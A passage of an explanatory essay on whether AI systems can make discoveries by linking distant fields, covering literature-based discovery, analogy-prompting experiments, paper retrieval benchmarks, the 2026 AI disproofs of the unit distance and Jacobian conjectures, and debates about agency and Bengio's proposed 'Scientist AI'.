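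In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues avoided part of that difficulty by testing predictions against later research, as *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* explains. Their program processed 3.3 million materials science abstracts and gave each word a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. They ranked materials by how close their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn differences in heat into electricity. To test the rankings, they used only text published before a given year and checked which materials were studied as thermoelectrics afterwards. The 50 highest-ranked materials were eight times as likely as a random material to be studied this way within five years.

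That is better evidence than the single fish oil example because it includes the misses too. But it partly measures what researchers were going to study anyway, and all of it comes from a single field.

### A daydreaming loop

Each of these programs needs a person to name a disease or a property. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen proposes one that doesn't. Gwern was trying to explain why language models, which know so much, had not at that time produced a major breakthrough. One possible reason is that they work only on what users ask, whereas people's minds wander and sometimes come back with an idea. The proposed loop imitates this in four steps:

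1. Pick two concepts at random from a large store of facts.
2. Ask a language model for a link between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a shared problem or a contradiction.
3. Ask a model to act as a critic and score the link from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the ideas that score well to the store, and start again.

The loop puts good ideas back into the store, so it can build combinations of three or more concepts from pairs. It would miss a combination of three concepts if no two of them are interesting together, but Gwern suspects such cases are too rare to be worth searching for.

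Based on a loose comparison with the human brain, Gwern guesses that undirected search for links might take up to 20 times as much computing as the useful work, and says that a good answer might cost about 100 times as much as an ordinary one. Neither figure is a measurement. Even at one cent a pair, trying all 500 billion pairs of a million concepts would cost $5 billion. Limiting the search to a user's own interests would be cheaper but might exclude the most valuable links, which may be the ones that look least likely.

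The critic is the weakest part of the loop. Gwern relies on the fact that judging is often easier than creating, as when someone laughs at a pun they couldn't have invented. But suppose that one random pair in 10,000 yields a valuable idea, and that the critic accepts 90% of the valuable ideas and only 1% of the worthless ones. Out of a million pairs, it accepts 90 valuable ideas and 9,999 worthless ones, so less than 1% of the ideas added to the store are valuable. The loop then builds on that store. Gwern recognizes that a search this wide will tend to find the critic's mistakes, and asks whether an outside authority should review ideas before the loop saves them.

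Anyone who hears a pun can judge whether it works, but testing whether fish oil keeps patients' fingers warm took a clinical trial, and even that left the question open. A critic that only reads the idea can't tell whether the treatment will work.

### Borrowing a solution through an analogy

It takes much less work to start from a known problem and use its structure to decide where to look. Andrew Shen and colleagues, whose system produced the comparison between brain signals and earthquakes, do this with two requests to a language model. In the first, the model lists the objects in a research problem and the relations between them, then describes a problem in another field that shares some of those relations. In the second, it uses that analogy to look for a method in the other field that the original field could borrow.

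They compared this with two simpler requests. In one, they asked the model only for solutions to the problem. In the other, they asked it to name other fields and find solutions there, without building an analogy first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each produced 50 solutions per method for each of 50 biomedical problems.

To measure variety, the researchers used the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. It starts from a table of how similar each item is to each other item, divides the table by the number of items, and takes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, numbers that summarise how the similarity is spread:

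$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

A pair of identical solutions scores 1, and a pair with nothing in common scores 2. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and scores about 1.4. The table gives the scores for the 150 solutions to each problem, averaged over the problems. It also shows how many solutions were new, as a range across models.

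| Request | Variety of fields | Variety of solutions | Judged novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any solution | 2.6 | 5.8 | 2–9% |
| A solution from another field | 2.8 | 8.3 | 22–38% |
| A solution found through an analogy | about 5.7 | about 15.9 | 50–69% |

Telling a model to look in other fields barely widened the range of fields it used. Adding one instruction, to build an analogy first, doubled the range. Even then, 150 attempts by three models amounted to fewer than six different fields, so the models still tended to return to familiar subjects, though less often.

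Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models that had produced the solutions, also judged their novelty by checking related papers to see whether anyone had already applied each solution to the problem. A foolish solution can easily pass that test, so the researchers also asked four specialists in biomedical AI to compare pairs of solutions, one found through an analogy and one from the other-field request. The specialists called the analogical solution more novel in 78% of their votes. They called it a reasonable approach in only 67%, compared with 86% for the other solution. Their agreement about which analogical solutions were reasonable was little better than chance.

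Four other specialists compared analogies by how well their objects matched. Their preferences agreed with Claude's scores only 60% of the time, and with one another's less often than chance would predict. If experts can't tell a sound mapping from a weak one by reading it, the only way to find out is to try the solution. The system's sources were farther from the problem than the sources in published papers that had used an analogy, but this may not be an advantage, because the evidence on distance is mixed.

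### Cells and consumers

Shen and colleagues tried four cases, the most detailed of which concerns predicting how cells respond to a drug. Existing programs tend to predict the average response, but cells of the same kind can react quite differently. The model compared cells to consumers. A change in monetary policy affects households differently depending on their finances. Total demand hides these differences, just as an average hides the differences between cells.

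Economists handle such variety with finite mixture models, which treat a population as several groups mixed together. If $x$ describes the activity of a cell's genes, the model gives its probability as

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $\pi_k$ is the share of cells in group $k$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve with centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$. Suppose a drug raises the activity of one gene by 10 units in half the cells and has no effect on the rest. The average rise is 5, although no cell's activity rises by that amount. A mixture of two equal groups, centred on 0 and 10, describes both responses.

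The researchers tested the idea on one of the six datasets in a public benchmark. They also combined it with an existing program by shifting the groups so that their average matched that program's prediction.

| Method | Error in the range of responses (lower is better) | Match with the average change (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 1.65 | 0.47 |
| Mixture model alone | 0.42 | 0.08 |
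| Both combined | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The mixture model alone predicted the average poorly. The combination cut the error in the range of responses nearly thirteenfold, with almost no loss of accuracy on the average.

It probably did not need economics. Mixture models are standard tools in statistics, and astronomers and machine-learning researchers use them too. In describing the problem, the researchers had also said that existing models learn only the average and that they wanted the full diversity of responses. A statistician given that description might well have suggested a mixture at once.

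Another of the four cases drew on a stranger source, chess programs, which give each piece a value that depends on its square and change these values gradually between the opening and the endgame. The model applied this idea to short strands of genetic material used as drugs, in which the effect of a pattern depends on where it occurs. Adding position values to a simple statistical model improved its predictions on five of six data sets when the researchers divided the data at random, and on all six when they divided it another way. Here too there was a nearer source, since biologists have long scored DNA sequences with tables of values for each position.

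### Finding the right paper

A system can also look for a published paper that would help and leave the invention to people. Students given a new story mostly remembered earlier stories with similar characters, and search engines for papers have much the same weakness.

Jung and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 questions, 50 from each of 26 fields. They started from the roughly 9% of cross-topic citations that had passed their test for analogy, and had a language model write a short question stating only the citing paper's problem. For the paper on diffusion models, the question described the task of learning to generate data, and the right answer was Jarzynski's work on thermodynamics. The candidates for each question were the right paper and 150 decoys that looked relevant but that a model had judged unhelpful.

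| Method | Right paper in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Random order | 7% |
| SPECTER2, trained on scientific citations | 9% |
| Best ordinary retrievers | 26% |
| Best retriever after special training | 70% |
| Language model that reads the candidates | 81% |

A typical retriever turns the question and each paper into a list of numbers and picks the papers whose lists are closest to the question's. This is fast enough for millions of papers, but it mostly finds papers on the same subject. One such retriever, SPECTER2, did hardly better than chance, probably because it learned that papers are alike when one cites the other, and most citations are to papers in the same field. The language model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, read the candidates and eliminated them in rounds until ten were left. It put the right paper first 58% of the time.

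Gentner and her colleagues attributed people's poor recall of analogies to a similar quick search. Training can improve this kind of search, at least in machines. One retriever's score rose from 17% to 69% after training on 10,573 examples. It improved greatly even on questions from broad areas of science excluded from its training, so it had learned more than which topics go together.

The 81% result is weak evidence of how well the language model would do in a real library. Suppose the right paper ranks tenth, behind nine decoys, which are 6% of all the decoys. If 6% of a library of ten million papers also ranked above it, a researcher would have to get through 600,000 papers first. The true number would be smaller, because most papers are easier to reject than these decoys. But reading millions of papers with a language model for every question would be expensive, so a practical system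 would first use a trained retriever to make a short list, and the language model would never see the papers the retriever missed.

Language models also made most of the labels. They classified citations as analogies or not, wrote the questions and rated the decoys. A person who checked these judgements agreed with them closely (0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model doing the search may still have had an advantage from rating usefulness in the same way as the model that made the labels.

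In *Same Problem, Different Field*, Kulikowski (2026) uses a language model to rewrite each paper before searching, so that it describes what the paper computes without naming the field or the method. PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages, becomes a random walk on a network, so it matches the calculations that other fields use to rank journals or sports teams. This is close to Gentner's rule of dropping attributes and keeping relations. In a test with 109 papers, rewriting the papers this way raised a ranking score from 0.22 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect.

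The harder test was to find pairs that nobody had planted in the collection. Among 501 papers, three language models judged eight of the 30 highest-ranked new pairs to be worth pursuing, and none of 30 random pairs. Kulikowski then carried out four of the borrowings. In one, free software written for a general statistical problem reproduced the results of a specialised program that calculates antibiotic doses, which might save a hospital money but did not give it a new answer.

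### What is left to people

Swanson chose Raynaud's syndrome because he had it. He also suffered from migraine, and *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* argues that his illnesses determined which of countless possible links he examined. The newer systems also depend on people's choices. Shen and colleagues took their 50 test problems from published papers, and every question that Jung and colleagues used came from a problem that a researcher had already chosen and found a useful source for. An open problem may have no such source. Only the daydreaming loop would choose its own subjects, and even there someone has to fill the store and decide what the critic should reward.

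Testing is easier to automate when the data already exist. In the case of the cells and consumers, a coding agent wrote most of the program with little guidance and ran it on other scientists' measurements. Finding solutions cost about two cents a problem. Reading could not have replaced the fish-oil trial, which took 17 weeks and 32 patients.

Someone also has to decide that a link matters, and this step can fail. Swanson suggested magnesium for migraine in 1988 after finding eleven indirect connections between the two. A few researchers had already reported a direct connection. By his count in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, three of those reports had been cited twice in total before his paper. Over the next ten years, about 57 articles cited them, and all but two of those articles also cited Swanson.

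## What AI discoveries up to late 2026 drew on

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models had memorised practically all of human knowledge but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure, much as Swanson did with fish oil. The economist Alex Tabarrok joked that year that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He was less sure by February 2025, when he reprinted the question in the Marginal Revolution post *Dwarkesh's Question* and added that Patel had heard no good answers.

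Gwern's daydreaming loop was one attempt at an answer, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, offered another in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he considers inventing Go a greater feat than mastering it, and thinks the scientific equivalent of inventing Go is asking a question nobody else has thought of. He called existing models "yes-men on servers" because they agree readily and seldom challenge assumptions.

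The premise of Patel's question stopped being true in May 2026, when a model used algebraic number theory to refute a famous conjecture about points in a plane. Most experts had believed the conjecture, so the model did challenge an assumption, although people supplied the question. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, postdoctoral researcher Xiao Ma soon found that GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, could also refute the conjecture if given a small hint.

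### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five points can make at most seven such pairs. A row of points spaced one unit apart makes $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing makes about $2n$. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal steps have length one.

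If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point five steps along a row is one unit away, and so is a point three steps across and four up, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. A point well inside the grid then has 12 partners instead of four. If the spacing is $1/\sqrt{m}$, the partners correspond to the whole-number solutions of $a^2+b^2=m$, and some values of $m$ give many solutions.

| $m$ | Prime factors | Partners of each point |
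|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5, 13, 17, 29 | 64 |

Each new prime in the table doubles the number of partners. But the primes get larger, and the partners move further away in grid steps. In the last row they are 179 steps away, so a small grid would not contain them. With the best choice of $m$ for each grid, Erdős obtained

$$n^{\,1+C/\log\log n}$$

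pairs, where $C$ is a constant. Since $\log\log n$ grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In other words, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. He eventually offered $500 for an answer either way. The best upper limit anyone had proved, which dates from 1984, is proportional to $n^{4/3}$.

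The doubling in the table comes from number theory. If we write the grid point $(a,b)$ as $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of –1, the grid becomes a number system called the Gaussian integers. The squared length of $a+bi$ is $(a+bi)(a-bi)$. Some ordinary primes split in this system, such as $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. To find a number with squared length 65, we take one factor from each pair:

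$$(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i)=8-i$$

These give $4^2+7^2=65$ and $8^2+1^2=65$. Every further prime that splits offers another choice of two, which doubles the number of solutions.

### How the model beat the grid

OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May. Its researchers had given a collection of Erdős problems to a new general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics. Nine outside mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) then published a shorter version of the proof, with their comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

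The construction replaces the Gaussian integers with the integers of richer number fields. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, the roots of some polynomial, and every number that can be made from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Its degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its members, which is two for the field generated by $i$. In a field of high degree, a single ordinary prime can split into many factors.

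Erdős used more and more primes in one field, while the model used a fixed set of primes in fields of higher and higher degree. The mathematicians' simplified version needs only one prime, 101, which splits into one pair of factors in the Gaussian integers but into $f$ pairs in a suitable field of degree $2f$. If the factors from each pair appear $k$ times in total, there are $k+1$ choices for each pair and $(k+1)^f$ choices overall.

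Some of these choices are useless. In rich fields the factors are often "ideals", which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to actual numbers. The proof sorts the products of ideals into $h$ classes. At least one class must contain $1/h$ of the products or more, and dividing one member of a class by another gives an actual number. Dividing that number by its mirror image gives a number of length one, just as $(2+i)/(2-i)=(3+4i)/5$ does in the Gaussian integers. The field therefore contains at least

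$$\frac{(k+1)^f}{h}$$

usable steps of length one.

This is a gain only if $h$ doesn't grow too quickly and the field's integers don't become too thinly spread. A class field tower solves both problems. It is a sequence of fields, each containing the one before, in which only primes from a fixed list may behave irregularly. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that some of these towers never end. In the tower that Alon and colleagues use, $h$ is at most $r^{2f}$, where $r=510{,}510$, so the gain outweighs the loss when $k$ is much larger than $r^2$.

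To get points in a plane, the proof represents each number by $f$ complex coordinates, takes the numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed range, and keeps just one coordinate of each. Ignoring a factor of two, this produces at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f$ pairs, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed and $B$ is larger. Then

$$\text{pairs} \;\ge\; B^f = \left(A^f\right)^{\log B/\log A} \;\ge\; (\text{points})^{\log B/\log A}$$

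The exponent is greater than one and stays the same as $f$ grows, which Erdős thought impossible. In the simplified proof it exceeds one by about $6\times10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, one of the nine, raised it to 1.014, so doubling the number of points gives about 1% more than twice as many pairs.

### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the construction because a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

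1. Spend a lot of time on the problem.
2. Try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed.
3. Expect other number fields to repay a long exploration.
4. Know enough class field theory to see that existing results could finish the argument.

Only the last of these is specialised knowledge from another field. The rest concern what people believed and how they spent their time. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman did try, using number fields. He thought of the distant idea, letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails, and gave it up.

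Sawin identifies a technical reason to give up on generalising Erdős's grid. The natural way to do it is to choose one richer field and take larger and larger regions of it. This gives Erdős's bound again, whatever the field, so nothing suggests that a better field would help. The improvement appears only when the region stays the same size and the field's degree grows.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if somebody had brought them together a month earlier and asked for one. Her claim is hard to judge because the experts had all already read the answer, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. But if Wood is right, the experts had lacked only a reason to look for a counterexample.

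Arul Shankar, who read the record of the model's reasoning, found that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from a wide range of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. By contrast, in the experiments that asked models for analogies, the models kept returning to two or three subjects. Understanding AI notes that even with the most computing power OpenAI tried, the model solves the problem only about half the time.

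### How distant the borrowing was

Erdős's grid already relied on number theory. Discrete geometry and algebraic number theory are usually classed as separate subjects, though, and OpenAI described the connection between them as a great surprise. Gowers imagines guiding an expert to the proof with hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample" and then "take the best known construction and generalize it". He thinks those two would lead a suitable expert well into the argument, though neither mentions another subject. Sawin suggested a third, more specific hint, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded.

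Gowers contrasts this with work by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, who nearly settled a related problem about the smallest number of different distances that $n$ points can have. He suspects that finding their proof would take a longer series of hints, because it involved several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question. If so, the human proof drew on more distant ideas than the machine's did.

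Mathematicians had also used class field towers in geometry before. Alon and colleagues mention that Hendrik Lenstra used them in 1986 to construct error-correcting codes, and that others used them a year later to pack spheres. Those problems involve spaces of many dimensions, where points from a high-dimensional field are natural to try. Using class field towers in the plane was new. So the analogy was distant for most people who worked on the problem but fairly close for a number theorist who knew about the codes. Like Poincaré's work on Fuchsian functions, it is good evidence that knowing several branches of mathematics helps a mathematician, but it has no bearing on whether knowledge of everyday life helps.

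### The Jacobian counterexample

Two months later, another famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, was disproved, with no sign that the disproof drew on a distant source. The conjecture took its modern form in 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return the values of several polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes any small region. The conjecture is that another polynomial map can always undo such a map.

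On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted this map, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, but the map sends three different points, $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, to the same place, so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this with a page of algebra. Finding the map by brute force would have been much harder. Terence Tao calculates in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while three general polynomials of the same degree have only 360 coefficients in total.

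Tao explains the map using polynomial multiplication. A typical cubic has three roots, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, up to constant multiples. Multiplying the two factors is therefore a three-to-one operation. But as long as the linear factor's root differs from the other two, it can still be told apart from them after a small change in the cubic, so the operation can be undone locally. The remaining trick is to pick a slice of the cubics for which the pairs of factors correspond exactly to ordinary three-dimensional space.

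Other explanations appeared within days. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) describes one that Andy Jiang found a day later, also with AI. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) builds counterexamples in every higher dimension using another explanation, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. All the explanations belong to algebra and algebraic geometry, the conjecture's own fields.

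These explanations came afterwards, so they don't establish how Fable found the map. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, as saying that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao had already used the term "proof indigestion" for the wider problem of machines producing proofs faster than people can explain them, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*.

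### Smaller results in mathematics and medicine

In several less famous results, people supplied part of the connection. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, from April 2026, describes five mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve to study the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. They asked it for pairs of shuffles that score highly on a measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines, which shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of two. The mathematicians worked out what the short program was doing and realised that the shuffles between each pair formed a hypercube, a cube in many dimensions, which nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to find.

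Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues had a more even exchange with a system built on Google's Gemini. They were studying how spheres fit inside certain spaces, and the system proved a simple case. The proof exposed a structure they had not seen, which suggested how the general argument should go, and the system then filled in the details. Vakil does not know whether to credit the idea to the people or the model. Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to answer a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method. The proof took three days of conversation and a few more days of work. ChatGPT repeatedly produced false proofs that contained useful steps, which Ryu kept.

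In medicine, a very narrow system identified an antibiotic in a compound that scientists had once investigated for diabetes. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules, using measurements of whether each one stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then had it score about 6,000 compounds that other researchers had developed as drugs. It picked out the diabetes compound, which they named halicin and which cleared infections in mice. The network had learned nothing about diabetes. It found a use for the compound in another branch of medicine by recognising chemical features, without the kind of breadth that matters to the argument about general intelligence.

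Systems built on language models have drawn more on the literature, but mostly on closely related research. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used its system Robin to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells in the eye to clear away debris, and after a round of experiments it suggested ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma, another eye disease.

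The same year, Google's AI co-scientist generated hypotheses about how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. Its leading suggestion was that they travel in virus shells and attach to tails from different viruses. A team led by José Penadés at Imperial College London had just confirmed this in unpublished experiments. But the team had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, so the suggestion was only a small extension of a known finding.

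| Result | Target field | Source of the key idea | Who made the link | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof (2026) | Discrete geometry | Algebraic number theory, already present in Erdős's grid | The model | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian counterexample (2026) | Algebraic geometry | Apparently the same field | The model, by an unclear route | Short calculation, then proof-checking software |
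| Hypercubes among shuffles (2026) | Combinatorics | Elementary geometry | People studying a model's program | The mathematicians' own analysis |
| Spheres in special spaces (2026) | Algebraic geometry | Same field | People and a model together | Line-by-line reading |
| Ryu's optimisation proof (2025) | Optimisation | Same field | Ryu and ChatGPT together | Ryu's own checking |
| Halicin (2020) | Antibiotics | A compound from diabetes research | A network trained only on molecules | Bacteria and mice |
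| Ripasudil (2025) | Macular degeneration | A glaucoma drug | Robin | Cells grown in a laboratory |
| Virus tails (2025) | Bacterial genetics | Same field | Penadés's team, then separately the co-scientist | Laboratory experiments |

As far as anyone can tell, none of these results drew on everyday experience, and the unit distance disproof is the only one in which a model clearly applied a theory from one field to another. The eight cases were chosen for their interest, so they can't show how common either is, but the pattern resembles what Dunbar found in the laboratories he studied, where nearly all the useful comparisons came from closely related research.

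### Breadth and depth

Tao told Patel in early 2026, before the unit distance disproof, that AI models "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth". By then people had used AI to solve about 50 of some 1,100 Erdős problems. Hardly anyone had written about most of those 50, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result. Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. Such machines sometimes reach the tops of low walls that people could not, but they cannot stop at a handhold halfway up a cliff and continue from there. He also predicted that an AI might solve a famous problem by luck, by finding a shortcut that everyone else had missed.

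The unit distance disproof fits that prediction closely. It took wide knowledge and patience, and most of the difficult mathematics came from existing theory. The Jacobian counterexample fits less well, because it seems not to have drawn on knowledge of many fields, and Tao's count of equations makes luck an unlikely explanation.

Tao also said in the interview that existing methods usually solve about 80% of the problem in a paper for a top journal, and that somebody has to invent a technique for the rest. He had not yet seen a model do that. The unit distance disproof did not test this claim because, as Understanding AI points out, the model applied existing ideas and introduced no new technique. The Jacobian counterexample might test it, depending on how Fable found the map. Gowers predicted in May that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier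 than expected, and Alpöge's map, which followed two months later, is a good candidate. Tao's distinction between applying existing methods and inventing new ones is safer as a description of the models of early 2026 than as a forecast.

### Failures and checks

Failed attempts at proofs rarely make the news. Tao told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He estimated that when researchers ran models of early 2026 on whole lists of Erdős problems, the models solved 1% or 2%. At that rate, trying all 600 problems then open would yield between six and twelve solutions, and someone who read only the announcements would greatly overestimate how often the models succeed. The rate has surely risen since, but the reporting bias remains. Nobody has published a count of the distant ideas that models tried and dropped, so it is no easier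 to say how often such ideas work for models than for Darwin or Kepler.

It is also difficult to tell where a model got an idea. Wood points out that the model's version of the unit distance paper did not cite closely related earlier work. Readers would assume that a human author who did this had come up with the ideas independently, but a model has, in some sense, already been exposed to all of that work in training. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the record of the model's reasoning probably shows it using a 2021 paper by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna.

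Mathematics is unusually well suited to trying many unlikely ideas, because results can be checked quickly and conclusively. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to examine the unit distance proof, soon convinced himself that it was correct. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed Alpöge's map by computer within about a day of the announcement. In astronomy, a correct idea can look worse than its rival for generations. Tao notes that Copernicus's sun-centred system predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the ancient earth-centred one until Kepler improved it. In biology, Penadés's team spent years on the experiments behind their answer about virus tails, and finding out whether ripasudil slows blindness requires trials on patients.

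## Whether broad knowledge is enough without general agency

OpenAI's researchers gave the unit distance conjecture to the model that refuted it, and mathematicians later judged the value of its answer. So a machine may not need every ability that a scientist uses, if people or other software can supply the rest.

### The parts of agency

LawZero, a nonprofit research group that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helps lead, divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, all of which vary by degree. In research, agency covers at least six activities: choosing a problem, directing attention, persisting, running experiments, learning from the results and judging which results matter. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, discuss two discoveries in which these activities were divided very differently.

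In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, was checking the charts from a new radio telescope when she noticed "scruff" that kept coming back in one patch of sky. She couldn't explain it, so she collected more data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The source was a pulsar, a previously unobserved kind of star that sends out regular radio pulses.

The other discovery is FunSearch's rule for packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. A standard rule called best fit puts each item in the bin where it will leave the least space. If an item takes up 30 units, and one bin has 40 units free while another has 80, best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which may be too small for anything else. FunSearch's rule packs items tightly but tends to avoid such gaps. A language model wrote candidate rules, and a program scored each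 one by the number of bins it used. FunSearch then gave the model some of the best rules and prompted it to improve on them. This cycle ran about a million times.

| Part of agency | Pulsar | Packing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Hewish, who wanted to study quasars | The researchers |
| Directing attention | Bell Burnell | The model, guided by earlier high-scoring rules |
| Persisting | Bell Burnell | A loop in the software |
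| Running experiments | Bell Burnell | An automatic test |
| Learning from results | Bell Burnell and Hewish | A database of the best rules |
| Judging importance | Hewish and other astronomers | The researchers |

FunSearch's software did everything between the statement of the problem and the judgement of the result. But nobody had posed the question that the discovery of the pulsar answered. A program that scored the telescope's data only by how many quasars it found would have discarded the scruff. Duede and Friedman suggest that a suitably programmed machine could have kept gathering data as Bell Burnell did. It would also have needed a way to tell the scruff from the many other odd marks that a radio telescope records, most of which are interference. As Bensinger argued, scientists have to ignore most of what they could think about.

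Software can also help choose problems. Khosrowi (2025), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, discusses systems that predict coming discoveries and recommend questions to scientists. Such a system may mostly recommend what researchers were about to study anyway. The program that ranked thermoelectric materials had the same weakness.

Experiments are harder to hand over to AI. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems that use automated laboratories to run a repeated cycle: they propose a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, process the results and start again. This can work only where a machine can handle the materials. According to *AI cannot automate science* (Buccella, 2026), AI systems also sometimes recommend unrealistic or irrelevant experiments because they lack common sense. Experiments have so far confirmed few AI discoveries,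 according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

### The Oracle of Delphi

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They accepted that models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted, but denied that intelligence requires either. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which in their version gives accurate answers but speaks only when asked.

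Will Conner, a reader of the site, objected that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. He thought the four had dismissed this idea with very little argument. That complaint is fair, but the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "intelligence". What people could do with an oracle matters more for science.

People could do a great deal with an oracle. An astronomer could give it a year of charts and ask what was odd about them. It could even help to choose problems, since someone could ask which problem in a field would be most worth a year's work. But people would still have to ask the questions and make any observations that the answers depended on. The Oracle in the comparison is accurate by definition, but language models make mistakes, so people would also have to check a model's answers.

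According to Johnson, writing for the university, the *Nature* commentary sorts the evidence for intelligence into three levels, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert problem solving, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. The commentary says that models have reached the first two levels and that general intelligence does not require the third. If that is right, a machine could, like most people, be generally intelligent without making great discoveries. The argument therefore leaves open whether great discoveries need agency.

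### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building something like an oracle, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it, because they fear that people could lose control of powerful systems that pursue goals. One part of it would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to calculate how probable an answer is. The system would favour short theories, halving a theory's initial probability for each extra bit needed to describe it.

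Scientists also have to design experiments, which looks more like pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues treat it as another calculation. A useful experiment is one whose result is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. If $T$ is the true theory and $Y$ the result, the expected gain from an experiment is

$$\text{gain} = H(T) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(T \mid Y)\right]$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible results.

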